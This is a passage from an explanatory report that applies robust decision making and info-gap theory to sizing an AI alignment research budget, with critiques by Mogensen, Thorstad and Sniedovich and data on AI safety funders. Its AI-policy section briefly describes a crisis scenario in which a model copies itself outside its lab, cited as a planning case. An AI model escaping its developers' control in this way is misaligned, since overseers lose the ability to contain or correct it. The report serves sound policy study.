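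Their model simulated a population of energy users choosing among technologies with high, medium and low emissions. The users differed in what they wanted from a technology, learned about its performance from one another, and could make it cheaper by adopting it. The model had more than 40 inputs, many of them poorly known. A search program looked for combinations of inputs that reproduced the energy market of 1995 and did not make new technology spread faster than seemed possible from the historical record. It found 1,611 plausible futures, in which annual carbon emissions a century ahead differed by more than a factor of ten.

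Both policies could change over time. The tax started at $100 per ton of carbon and rose by 5 percent a year, but fell back to $100 if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy paid 40 percent of the cost of low-emission technology. It ended permanently once that technology had half the market, or if its share was still below a fifth after 15 years.

Robalino and Lempert then narrowed the uncertainties to five key inputs. Four strongly affected how low-emission technology spread: how quickly it became cheaper with use, how quickly users learned from one another, how much their preferences differed, and how averse to risk they were. The fifth was the damage from climate change. Robalino and Lempert varied these five, held the other inputs at their averages, and measured each policy's regret in lost GDP.

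The tax alone did best when users were similar, learned little from one another and could not make the technology much cheaper by adopting it. The combination of tax and subsidy did better when these effects were larger. A subsidy alone was never viable. The study found that to prefer the combination, a policymaker would have to believe there was roughly a one-in-three chance that the market failures were important. It did not estimate how likely each kind of world was.

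As a final test, Robalino and Lempert used a search program to check about 5,000 more combinations of inputs for cases in which the tax alone did better. They found a few, such as futures in which users learned nothing from one another or the price of energy had no effect on growth. In some other cases, the results varied too much by chance to tell which policy was better. They also admitted that they could not tie all five inputs to real data, and that their model of how users learn was "almost certainly a poor representation" of real networks.

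In their July 2026 climate study, which found that minimax regret favours eliminating emissions by 2050, Rennels and colleagues applied the same approach to expert disagreements about the model itself. Within each model, they averaged over the quantities with accepted probabilities, but they gave no probabilities to the models themselves. About 80 percent of the 100 policies they tested eliminated emissions only after 2050, and 30 percent only after 2100, so the selected policy was among the strictest. Besides the damage from warming, the main source of large regrets was uncertainty about how population, income and emissions will grow. They chose from the 100 policies and did not go on to design a new one, so the study covers only part of the RDM cycle.

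### How many futures each budget passes in

Suppose the government will accept a regret of up to 0.10 years of GDP. Spending nothing extra stays within that limit in 9 of the 12 futures, and each of the two budgets does so in 8. If the limit is 0.15, the large budget stays within it in 10 futures, more than either alternative.

| Largest acceptable regret | Nothing extra | Small budget | Large budget |
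|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.09 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.15 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.50 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| 1.00 | 11 | 11 | 12 |

The winning budget changes at a threshold close to 0.10 because that is what the large budget costs. If the risk turns out to be 0.01 percent, the government will have wasted nearly all of the money, and its regret will be between 0.098 and 0.101. Choosing the threshold therefore mostly means deciding whether the government could accept wasting the whole budget. A finance minister can judge that without any view on AI, although the answer also depends on what else the money could have bought.

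### Finding where a budget fails

Anyone can read the failures off a table of twelve futures, but analysts usually need an algorithm when there are thousands. A common choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a "box" that contains every future. It then tries cutting a thin slice off either end of the range of each uncertain input, and makes whichever cut leaves the highest proportion of failures in the box. It repeats this until the box is small and consists mostly of failures. It can then widen the box where a cut was unnecessary. To look for a second kind of failure, it removes the futures in the first box and starts again.

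Analysts judge a box by its *coverage*, the share of all failures that fall inside it, and its *density*, the share of the futures inside it that are failures. With a threshold of 0.15, spending nothing extra fails in three futures: two where the research would work well and the risk is 3 or 12 percent, and one where it would work a little and the risk is 12 percent. A box defined as "the risk is at least 3 percent and the research would not backfire" contains all three failures and one success, so its coverage is 100 percent and its density is 75 percent. Narrowing the box to "the risk is at least 3 percent and the research would work well" raises density to 100 percent but lowers coverage to 67 percent.

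Larger problems have the same trade-off. *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to the EMA Workbench software package for this kind of analysis, gives an example in which 89 of 882 futures are of interest. PRIM finds a box of 45 futures, all of interest, but the box leaves out nearly half of the 89 and takes six conditions to describe. An analyst might prefer a looser box with only two conditions, which a minister could remember.

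The large budget's failures are easier to describe. At a threshold of 0.15, it fails only if the research backfires *and* the risk is 3 percent or more. That box has perfect coverage and density. Making the research more productive would not remove either failure, and a better forecast of the risk would do so only if it ruled out the higher levels. The budget therefore needs protection against backfire, above all against capability spillover, which is the cause of backfire in the running example.

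### Redesigning the large budget

Suppose the government spends part of the large budget on preventing spillover, without increasing the total. Researchers have to test whether each new method makes models more capable, and they share the riskier methods only with labs that agree to limits on their use. If the research backfires, it adds 1 percent to the risk instead of 5. The precautions leave less money for research, so effectiveness falls from 20 to 19 percent in the best case and from 5 to 4.75 percent in the middle case. These figures are invented, like the others in the example.

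At a threshold of 0.15, the guarded budget passes in 11 of the 12 futures. It fails when there is a backfire and the risk is 12 percent, where its regret is 0.24, compared with 0.82 for the original version. It would pass in all 12 if a backfire added no more than about 0.35 percent to the risk and the precautions reduced effectiveness by no more than about one percentage point. A funder could give those two figures to the programme's designers as targets.

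The redesign does not help a government that accepts a regret of at most 0.10. At that limit, the guarded budget passes in 7 futures, one fewer than the original, because its price alone uses up the allowed regret, even before counting any harm it does. Such a government needs a cheaper programme, or one that starts small and grows only if early results are good.

The government can also ask what it would have to believe to choose the original large budget, as Robalino and Lempert did for the subsidy. Suppose that a high risk is equally likely to be 3 or 12 percent, a low risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.38 percent, and research that doesn't backfire is equally likely to work well or a little. If the chance of backfire is one in three, the large budget has the lowest expected loss when the chance of a high risk is above 18 percent. If the chance of backfire is one in two, the chance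 of a high risk has to be above 34 percent. If the chance of backfire is above about 64 percent, the large budget is never best, however likely a high risk is. People who refuse to give a precise probability may still be willing to say whether it is above or below one of these thresholds.

### Whether counting brings probabilities back

Mogensen and Thorstad raise two challenges to robust satisficing. One is that it may depend on the probabilities it is supposed to avoid. Counting the futures in which an option passes gives the same ranking as treating the futures as equally likely and scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the futures are equally likely, the large budget's 10 passes out of 12 are an 83 percent chance of passing. The inventors of an early robustness measure, published in 1972, acknowledged this equivalence.

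The result therefore depends on which futures are on the list, as it did for the rule of equal weights. Suppose someone adds risks of 20 and 30 percent, each with the same three levels of effectiveness. At a threshold of 0.10, the large budget now passes in 12 of 18 futures and spending nothing extra passes in 11, so the winner changes even though there is no new evidence. The US government once prepared 15 planning scenarios for national emergencies, and 12 of them involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues point out that this skewed the list of capabilities the government concluded it needed.

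A more sophisticated version counts probability assignments instead of futures. An option is robust if its expected value is good enough under most of the assignments that the evidence allows. Savage objected to this kind of reasoning. If you think it equally likely that the correct probability of catastrophe is 1 percent or 5 percent, then your own probability is 3 percent, and you may as well use it to calculate expected value.

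Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply to Savage's argument, which assumes that exactly one of the probabilities is correct and that we don't know which. But if the evidence is too thin to support any single number, the whole set is the right response to it, and no member is the "true" one. The share of the set that favours an option is then not a probability.

Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this reply will persuade. RDM's own developers often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct ones exist. The reply also fails for the simpler version of the method, because exactly one of the listed futures will come true. Mogensen and Thorstad think that version is harder to defend against the charge that it relies on hidden probabilities, and the same charge applies to the table of passes above.

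Counting probabilities also leaves a practical problem. Suppose the risk is 3 percent and the evidence is consistent with any chance of backfire from 30 to 90 percent. With a threshold of 0.10 years of GDP, the large budget is good enough at any chance up to 80 percent, which covers 83 percent of the range. The small budget is good enough over 64 percent of the range and spending nothing extra over 54 percent, so the large budget ranks first. Spending nothing extra ranked first under maxmin expected utility, which used only the 90 percent figure.

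But the result depends on the scale. We could equally well describe the same range in odds, from 3 to 7 up to 9 to 1. On that scale, the large budget is good enough over 42 percent of the range, spending nothing extra over 89 percent, and the small budget over 92 percent, so the small budget does best. Even if the measure isn't a probability, someone has to choose it, and the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

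### Why settle for good enough

The other challenge is that, even if robustness matters, the test in each future could be "best" instead of "good enough". The domain criterion, an older rule that Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s, picks the option that is *best* under the most probability assignments. If we apply the same idea to the twelve futures, spending nothing extra wins because it is best in seven of them, compared with four for the large budget and one for the small budget.

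The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for a way of searching, such as looking at houses one at a time and taking the first that meets your requirements because looking at every house would take too long. That reason doesn't apply to a government that already has all three budgets in front of it. The philosopher Michael Slote argued that you may sometimes accept a good enough price for your house even when a higher one is available at no extra effort. Mogensen and Thorstad don't need this stronger claim, because they suggest that being robustly good enough could be necessary for choosing an option but not sufficient. If several options met the requirement equally well, the government could choose among them on other grounds, and would never have to accept one that was clearly worse.

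Their main argument compares the decision to an election in which each probability assignment is a voter. The domain criterion resembles plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, where voters approve every candidate they find acceptable and the one with the most approvals wins.

A well-known weakness of plurality voting is that similar options can split the vote. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60 percent of voters prefer a mixture of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone, so the mixture wins. If there are two versions of the mixture, one with a more generous subsidy, and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30 percent. The tax then wins, although most voters like it less than either version. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would approve of the other too, so the split would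 not make the tax win.

Policies are especially easy to divide into versions. A government that spends nothing extra on research can return the money to taxpayers, repay debt or save it. If the best use varies slightly among the seven futures in which spending nothing is best, the three versions might be best in three, two and two futures. The large budget would then rank first because it is best in four. Counting the futures in which each option is acceptable avoids this, because all three versions would be acceptable in almost the same futures.

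### Regret or a fixed standard

The analogy also counts against RDM's usual definition of "good enough". Approval voting is safe from such effects only if a voter's approval of one candidate does not depend on who else is standing. Regret does depend on the other options. Take the inspection programme from the discussion of minimax regret, which costs as much as the large research budget and helps only where research would backfire. If the government adds it to the list and accepts a regret of up to 0.10, the number of passes changes as follows:

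| Option | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 9 | 7 |
| Small budget | 8 | 7 |
| Large budget | 8 | 8 |
| Inspection | – | 7 |

Inspection does not win, but its presence hands victory to the large budget.

Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard, such as a maximum loss that doesn't depend on the alternatives. They add that this fits how people think about catastrophes. If global warming made the Earth uninhabitable, we would call it a catastrophe even if we learned that nobody could have prevented it, in which case no one would have any regret in the technical sense. RDM's developers prefer regret because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters much more to keep irrelevant options from affecting the decision.

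A fixed standard is less helpful in the running example. If the government sets the limit at a loss of one year of GDP, all three options pass in the same six futures, those with a risk of 0.38 percent or less, and fail in the other six. With a limit of three years, the large budget passes in one more future than the others. The level of risk affects the loss much more than the budget does, so whether an option passes depends mainly on whether the risk turns out to be low. Regret seems more useful for choosing a budget, provided the government settles the list of serious options first and does not let anyone add to it for tactical reasons.

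Even if approval voting is better than plurality voting, a third method might be better than both. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest obstacle to their defence. One such method compares the options two at a time. Spending nothing extra does better than the large budget in 8 of the 12 futures and better than the small one in 7, so it would win. Pairwise comparison needs no threshold, but it treats a saving of 0.009 years of GDP in one future as equal to a loss of 2.78 years in another. That seems a poor way to choose a budget when the options differ most in the dangerous futures.

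### A method without a long-run record

Evidence of how RDM has worked in practice could help settle these arguments, and its developers wrote in 2006 that its advantages "must be empirically tested". Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this is not yet possible for long-term policy, because the method is only a few decades old and the policies will take much longer to play out. The existing evaluations cover how people use RDM's tools and what they think of them, not whether the decisions turned out well.

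There is evidence that traditional forecasting and planning do badly under deep uncertainty, but it doesn't favour RDM over other alternatives to them. For now, the case for robust satisficing has to rest mostly on its reasoning. Scenario discovery is easier to defend, because a government can use it to learn that its research budget fails through spillover, and can act on that whichever decision rule it later uses.

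### What AI policy has done with it

People who work on AI policy have begun to recommend this approach. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises decision-makers to use forecasts to set out a range of futures, not as "point estimates to optimize around". Leading AI labs publish safety policies covering which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what safeguards they will then require. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) finds these policies strong on preventing harm within one company but weak on what everyone should do if prevention fails.

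In one of Mengesha's scenarios, a model copies itself outside the lab but then fails to improve itself, so nobody is sure how dangerous it is. The labs' policies have no explicit trigger or agreed response for such a case. Mengesha offers robust decision making as an alternative to relying on disputed forecasts, and proposes a public registry of scenarios. Labs, cloud providers, critical infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state in advance how they would respond to each scenario and what resources they would commit. The registry's staff could then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

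Mengesha accepts that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations about existential risk, but argues that the next dollar may do more good if it pays for preparation. Although Mengesha does not calculate a budget, a funder who agrees might keep its alignment budget and direct new money to preparation. In the running example, funding emergency response would be another option to test, and it might pass in futures where alignment research backfires.

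The closest thing to a completed application is the August 2026 pilot by Mengesha and colleagues. It covers four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To avoid picking only the scenarios that came to mind, the researchers defined three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, and looked for a scenario to match each of the eight combinations. They then asked how useful various government capabilities, such as the ability to restrict a model's deployment, would be in each scenario.

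The ranking of capabilities hardly changed under most of the decision rules tested, with mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries at or near the top. If that result holds, governments could start building those capabilities before agreeing on how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model met it in 32 percent, the highest share. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary and had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the response fail.

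These findings are provisional. The researchers identified 65 capabilities but rated only 13, each at most twice, and they supplied the ratings themselves. The pilot also includes no simulation or prices. It can suggest which capabilities a government should build first, but not how much to spend on them or on alignment research.

No one has yet used RDM to set the size of a safety budget. Proposals for a full simulation of AI policy include spending on alignment research among the options to test, but nobody has published a completed model. The main difficulty is modeling how spending affects risk. Robalino and Lempert could discard any future that did not match the energy market of 1995 or the speed at which earlier technologies had spread. There are no comparable records of how alignment research has changed the risk of catastrophe, so a simulation of safety budgets could rule out very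 few futures. It would have to keep some in which the research removes a fifth of the risk and others in which it increases the risk.

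## Measuring tolerance for error with info-gap theory

When an RDM study counts the futures in which a budget passes, the result depends on which futures are on the list. Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed at the Technion in Israel, does not require a list. A government starts with its best estimate of the risk, however poor, and asks how wrong that estimate could be before a budget stopped being good enough. Ben-Haim explained in a post for Integration and Implementation Insights (2019) that the name refers to the gap between what you know and what you need to know to make a responsible decision.

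The method comes from engineering. Ben-Haim's lecture slides *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load* (2024) use the example of a beam fixed at one end, like a radio tower or an aircraft wing. The designer has only an estimate of the force that will hit the beam, and can either stiffen the beam or make it absorb energy. Ben-Haim advises the designer to decide how much vibration is acceptable, then choose the design that stays within that limit under the widest range of forces, rather than try to minimise the predicted vibration.

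### An estimate, an error range and a requirement

Ben-Haim (2000) gives the formal definitions in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty*. An analysis needs a best estimate, a series of widening error ranges around it, and a requirement the outcome must meet.

The running example uses the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as the best estimate of the ten-year risk. It assumes for now that the large budget is certain to remove 20 percent of the risk and the small one 5 percent. If the error is proportional to the estimate, a range of size 50 percent contains every risk from 0.19 to 0.57 percent. A range of size zero contains only the estimate, and each range contains all the smaller ones. Nobody has to say how large the error could be or how likely each value in a range is. The requirement is a limit on the expected loss, such as one year of GDP.

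A budget's robustness is the size of the largest range in which it meets the requirement everywhere:

robustness = largest h for which the worst loss within range h ≤ tolerable loss

The worst loss in each range occurs at the highest risk, so in the example this becomes:

robustness = (tolerable loss − cost) / ((1 − effectiveness) × 0.0038 × 120) − 1

For the large budget and a tolerable loss of 1, this is 0.90 / 0.365 − 1, or about 147 percent, so the true risk could be almost two and a half times the estimate before the loss exceeded one year of GDP.

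| Tolerable loss (years of GDP) | Nothing extra | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Fails | 2% | Fails |
| 0.50 | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 0.58 | 27% | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 119% | 129% | 147% |
| 2 | 339% | 359% | 421% |

"Fails" means that the option misses the requirement even if the estimate is exactly right.

Every column rises as the government tolerates a larger loss. Ben-Haim proved that this holds generally and called the result a "gambler's theorem", because anyone who demands a better outcome has to accept less protection against error. The small budget has the lowest predicted loss, 0.443, but a government that tolerates no more than that has no protection against error, because the slightest underestimate of the risk would push the loss over the limit. Ben-Haim concludes that having the best predicted outcome is not a good enough reason to choose an option.

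The government need not fix its requirement in advance, because the table shows how each option's robustness changes with the tolerable loss. Each extra 0.1 years of tolerable loss adds about 27 percentage points to the robustness of the large budget, 23 to that of the small one and 22 to that of spending nothing extra. The large budget is less robust than the small one at first because of its cost, but the two are equal at a tolerable loss of 0.58 years, and above that the large budget is the most robust option.

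The two budgets tie at a loss of 0.58 because both produce it when the true risk is 0.5 percent, which is the break-even probability from the expected-value calculation. With only one unknown, the method gives a threshold that the government could have found with simple algebra. But it lets the government choose a side of that threshold by asking whether it could accept a loss of more than 0.58, rather than whether the risk is above 0.5 percent.

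### Robustness as a bet

A government might want the budget that is most likely to meet its requirement. Robustness involves no probabilities, but Ben-Haim (2012) argues in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* that the most robust option is often also the most likely to succeed. He cites evidence that foraging animals and investors commonly use robust strategies, which competition should have weeded out if they were bad bets.

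The claim is easy to verify when there is only one unknown. If the tolerable loss is 1, spending nothing extra meets the requirement as long as the true risk is at most 0.83 percent. The limit is 0.87 percent for the small budget and 0.94 percent for the large one. The large budget therefore succeeds in every case where the others do, and in some where they fail, so it can't be less likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities are. The argument doesn't carry over to several unknowns, because each option may then succeed in some cases where the other fails. Ben-Haim accepts that the more robust option isn't always the more likely to succeed.

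### Good surprises

The estimate can also be wrong in the government's favor. *Opportuneness* is the smallest error that would make a windfall possible, so a lower figure is better. Suppose the government would count a loss of only 0.15 years of GDP as a windfall. For the loss to be that small, the true risk would have to be at least 67 percent below the estimate with no extra spending, and 68 percent below with the small budget. With the large budget it would have to be 86 percent below, because the budget itself costs most of the 0.15 years.

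In this case the most robust option is also the least opportune. Ben-Haim expected this conflict to be common but found that the same change can sometimes improve both robustness and opportuneness. He suggests using opportuneness to break ties between options that are about equally robust. That seems right for a government worried about catastrophe, because it would save at most the budget if the risk proved lower than expected, but could lose many years of GDP if the risk proved higher.

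### The innovation dilemma

So far only the risk has been uncertain, but a new research programme may also work less well than expected. This makes the choice an example of what Ben-Haim calls an innovation dilemma, in which a critical need must be met, the present arrangement may not meet it, and a new one looks better but is much more uncertain. For instance, a new immunisation programme may have unknown side effects, and a genetically engineered crop may promise higher yields but do unexpected harm.

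For Ben-Haim, whether to change the present arrangement depends on what the decision-maker needs. They should change it if it is clearly inadequate and keep it if it reliably meets the need. Between these extremes, they should compare how much error each option can tolerate. This comparison can reverse the ranking that predicted outcomes alone would give. Ben-Haim (2025), in *Info-Gap Theory*, a summary of a talk, says the resolution of such a dilemma is "never unambiguous".

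To apply this to the running example, let the error in effectiveness grow at the same rate as the error in risk. At an error of 50 percent, the risk may be as high as 0.57 percent and the large budget may remove only 10 percent of it. At 100 percent the research may achieve nothing, and at 125 percent the large budget may add 5 percent to the risk, as in the backfire futures. The worst loss at error h is now:

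cost + (1 − effectiveness × (1 − h)) × 0.456 × (1 + h)

where 0.456 is the predicted loss with no extra spending. If the tolerable loss is 1, spending nothing extra still bears an error of 119 percent, because it doesn't rely on the research. The small budget now bears 115 percent and the large one only 98 percent, so the order is the reverse of the earlier one.

The small budget still has the lowest predicted loss, and it is the most robust option when the tolerable loss is below about 0.80. Above that, spending nothing extra is the most robust. By this measure, a more tolerant government would buy less research, because it can prepare for errors so large that the research might do no good at all. A government with a strict requirement can barely tolerate the status quo and needs the research to work.

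The result also depends on a choice that the method leaves to the analyst, which is how fast the two errors grow relative to each other. For a tolerable loss of 1:

| Growth of the effectiveness error, relative to the risk error | Nothing extra | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119% | 129% | 147% |
| One-fifth as fast | 119% | 126% | 131% |
| Half as fast | 119% | 121% | 116% |
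| Equally fast | 119% | 115% | 98% |

The large budget is the most robust if the effectiveness error grows less than about a third as fast as the risk error, the small budget if it grows about one-third to two-thirds as fast, and spending nothing extra if it grows faster than that.

Unlike break-even analysis, the method can show a government that its choice depends on how much more it trusts its estimate of effectiveness than its estimate of the risk, even if it distrusts both. One way to set the relative growth rates of the two errors is to use the extremes of the twelve futures. Going from 0.38 percent to the highest risk, 12 percent, is an error of about 3,060 percent, while going from 20 percent effectiveness to −5 percent is an error of 125 percent. Someone who considers these extremes equally far-fetched should let the effectiveness error grow about a twenty-fifth as fast as the risk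 error, which favours the large budget. But calling them equally far-fetched is close to judging their probability, which the method is meant to avoid.

### Sniedovich's objections

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, is the most persistent critic of info-gap theory. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) makes two main objections. One is that the method examines only the neighbourhood of the best estimate, even though that estimate is likely to be badly wrong under severe uncertainty.

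Sniedovich proves that the result doesn't depend on the size of the full range of possibilities, provided it extends a little beyond the largest error that the best option can tolerate. In the running example with only the risk uncertain, the large budget can tolerate an error of 147 percent, so the analysis covers risks only up to 0.94 percent. The result would be the same if the highest possible risk were 1 percent, 12 percent or 90 percent. Reaching the AI experts' 3 percent would take an error of 689 percent.

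Sniedovich illustrates the problem with an investor who divides money between two assets and needs a final value of at least 10 per unit invested. If the investor's best estimates of the two assets' values are 16 and 14, the info-gap solution is to put 60 percent into the first. If both estimates are 20, the solution is an even split, which appears almost twice as robust as the 60 percent solution. As the estimates change from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the recommended share in the first asset rises from zero to 100 percent. An investor who has little faith in the estimates has no reason to prefer any of these answers. If the estimates are good, Sniedovich argues, then the uncertainty isn't severe, so info-gap can't both rely on good estimates and be a method for severe uncertainty.

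His other objection is that info-gap is a form of maximin, not a new theory as Ben-Haim had described it. Suppose the government chooses a budget and an error size together, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst risk within that error of the estimate. The pair scores the error size if the budget meets the requirement at that risk, and zero if it doesn't. The large budget scores 1.47 with an error of 147 percent and zero with an error of 150 percent. Choosing the pair with the best worst-case score is maximin, and it gives the same answer as info-gap.

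Sniedovich doesn't object to maximin itself, which other methods apply to the whole range of possibilities. In his 2010 paper *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, he adds that info-gap robustness is the same as the "radius of stability", an established measure of how far a system can be disturbed before it fails.

### Ben-Haim's replies

In the 2012 paper, Ben-Haim calls Sniedovich's criticism "tendentious" and answers that every theory of robustness starts from the analyst's models. He argues that the method is not inherently local, because large robustness justifies confidence over a wide area, while small robustness justifies it only near the estimate. The analyst judges whether a given robustness is large enough.

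Ben-Haim replies that maximin and info-gap serve different purposes and suit different states of knowledge. Maximin measures how bad the worst case is, so someone must first specify a meaningful worst case. Even if nobody can put a limit on the models' error, it still makes sense to use info-gap to measure how wrong they can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. He says the two methods sometimes lead to different policies.

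Sniedovich (2022), reviewing a later account of the theory by Ben-Haim, traces the objections to his own 2006 report. In a 2009 study of flood risk, the engineer Jim Hall and a co-author tried to repair the theory by assuming that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. That would justify concentrating on values near the estimate, but Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, points out that the assumption is not part of Ben-Haim's theory. It would also be hard to defend for AI. A government that assumed a risk of 3 percent was much less likely than one of 0.5 percent would already have sided with the superforecasters against the AI experts.

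### Moving the best estimate to 3 percent

We can test the first objection by replacing the superforecasters' estimate with the AI experts'. At a 3 percent risk, all three options miss a requirement of 1, since even the large budget has a predicted loss of 2.98. The government has to relax its requirement, say to 4:

| Best estimate | What is uncertain | Nothing extra | Small budget | Large budget |
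|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Risk only | 777% | 821% | 969% |
| 3% | Risk only | 11% | 17% | 35% |
| 0.38% | Risk and effectiveness, equally fast | 777% | 600% | 421% |
| 3% | Risk and effectiveness, equally fast | 11% | 16% | 27% |

If only the risk is uncertain, changing its estimate changes how robust each option is but not how the options rank. Each option meets the requirement up to some maximum true risk, and the option with the highest maximum ranks first whatever the estimate. The objection therefore does not affect the ranking in this case, though the choice of requirement still matters.

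If effectiveness is uncertain too, the objection succeeds. For the same requirement, spending nothing extra is the most robust option with the lower estimate and the least robust with the higher one. This is partly because the ranges become absurd. An error of 421 percent allows for the possibility that the large budget increases the risk by 64 percent. But even if a backfire can never add more than 5 percent to the risk, spending nothing extra is still the most robust option with the lower estimate, tolerating an error of 777 percent against 715 percent for the large budget.

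Ben-Haim's reply is more useful as a warning about the outcome than as a defence of the ranking. With an estimate of 0.38 percent and a tolerable loss of 1, the most robust budget keeps the loss within that limit for errors of up to 147 percent, but the superforecasters and the AI experts differ by 689 percent. By Ben-Haim's own standard, a government that takes both groups seriously should not be confident that any of the three options will keep the loss below 1, but it still has to choose a budget.

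The second objection is mathematically correct, as the example shows. Suppose the government applies ordinary maximin to every risk up to 0.94 percent, with effectiveness known. The worst losses are about 1.13 with no extra spending, 1.08 with the small budget and 1.00 with the large one, so it chooses the large budget. Info-gap with a tolerable loss of 1 also selects the large budget, and shows that this budget fails just above 0.94 percent. The methods differ in whether the government starts with a range of risks and calculates the worst loss, as in maximin, or starts with a tolerable loss and calculates the range, as in info-gap.

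The difference still matters, because a finance ministry may find it easier to say what loss it could bear than how high the risk of catastrophe could be. Under minimax regret, it had to decide whether the futures with a 12 percent risk were credible. With info-gap it can avoid that decision, but only because the analysis may never reach a risk of 12 percent.

### Info-gap and RDM on the same problem

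In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) used both info-gap and RDM to compare paths for greenhouse gas emissions. Hall had used info-gap in earlier work, and Lempert was one of RDM's developers. They considered a world where warming might suddenly trigger a much larger change, and where people might learn about that danger over time.

They built on a model from *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012), which added a climate threshold to DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy. In this model, if carbon dioxide passes an unknown level, a major ocean current in the North Atlantic collapses, at great economic cost. According to Sniedovich's review of a draft, the comparison tested four strategies under 2,662 combinations of four uncertain quantities.

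Hall and colleagues found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". Both represent uncertainty as many plausible futures and look for strategies that do well despite it. But they differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities. The draft also said that both methods show decision-makers the trade-offs between options rather than strictly ranking them. Sniedovich objected that Ben-Haim, in his books, tells readers to choose the most robust option, which is a ranking. He also asked why anyone would search outward from an estimate when a computer could easily check four strategies in all 2,662 futures.

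In the running example, RDM favours the large budget, which stays within a regret limit of 0.15 in more of the twelve futures than either alternative. Info-gap also favours the large budget if the best estimate is 3 percent, the tolerable loss is 4 and both errors grow equally fast. But with an estimate of 0.38 percent and a tolerable loss of 1, it favours spending nothing extra. The methods disagree in this second case because the RDM count includes futures with a 3 or 12 percent risk, while the info-gap analysis stops before the risk reaches 3 percent.

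The methods also differ in how they handle good and bad surprises. Info-gap uses a separate function for each, so the government can see that the large budget protects it from a high risk but makes a windfall harder to achieve. Regret puts both on a single scale, where 0.10 years of GDP wasted on unnecessary research counts the same as 0.10 years lost because research that would have worked went unfunded.

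Sniedovich's criticism of the search seems fair when the list of futures is short and people agree on it. With twelve futures, a government may as well check them all. Info-gap is more useful when people can't agree where the list should end, as is usual in disputes over AI catastrophe.

### Using info-gap for AI

Nobody appears to have published an info-gap analysis of AI catastrophe or of a budget for alignment research. The closest recent work by the theory's inventor, *Asymmetric uncertainty and strategic interaction* (Ben-Haim, 2026), is about defence. It studies two adversaries who are uncertain about each other's intentions and capabilities, one much more than the other, and finds that this difference can lead them to behave differently. The paper might be a starting point for studying rival AI developers, but it does not address how much to spend on safety.

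Mengesha, who favours RDM, warns that AI policy plans based on a single forecast tend to end in overconfidence or in gridlock over the assumptions. An info-gap study would risk the same gridlock at its first step, choosing a best estimate, because the superforecasters and the AI experts would each want to use their own.

A government could run the analysis from both risk estimates, 0.38 and 3 percent, and look for a budget that is the most robust under each. With a tolerable loss of 4, the large budget meets that test if the error in the effectiveness estimate grows less than about a tenth as fast as the error in the risk estimate. The two groups could then stop arguing about the size of the risk and discuss how far to trust the estimate that the research removes a fifth of it.

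## Setting a funder's budget: portfolios, stages and triggers

In the running example, a government chooses a budget for a whole country, but a foundation or research agency controls only a small part of what a country spends and usually has other causes to support. The example's small budget, 0.1 percent of GDP, would be about $31 billion a year in the United States. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety together expect to give less than $2 billion in 2026.

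### What funders spend now

The largest of them is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Fieldbuilding means training people and starting organisations, so these totals cover more than alignment research. Technical AI safety alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

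The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, has estimates for the other funders. The table combines them with Coefficient Giving's own figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
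| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Smaller funders | About $30 million | About $50 million |
| Total | About $500 million | About $1.8 billion |

The total is rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and the Longview figure is double the amount for the first half of the year. The bulletin also estimates Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $400 million from the public grants of two of its funds.

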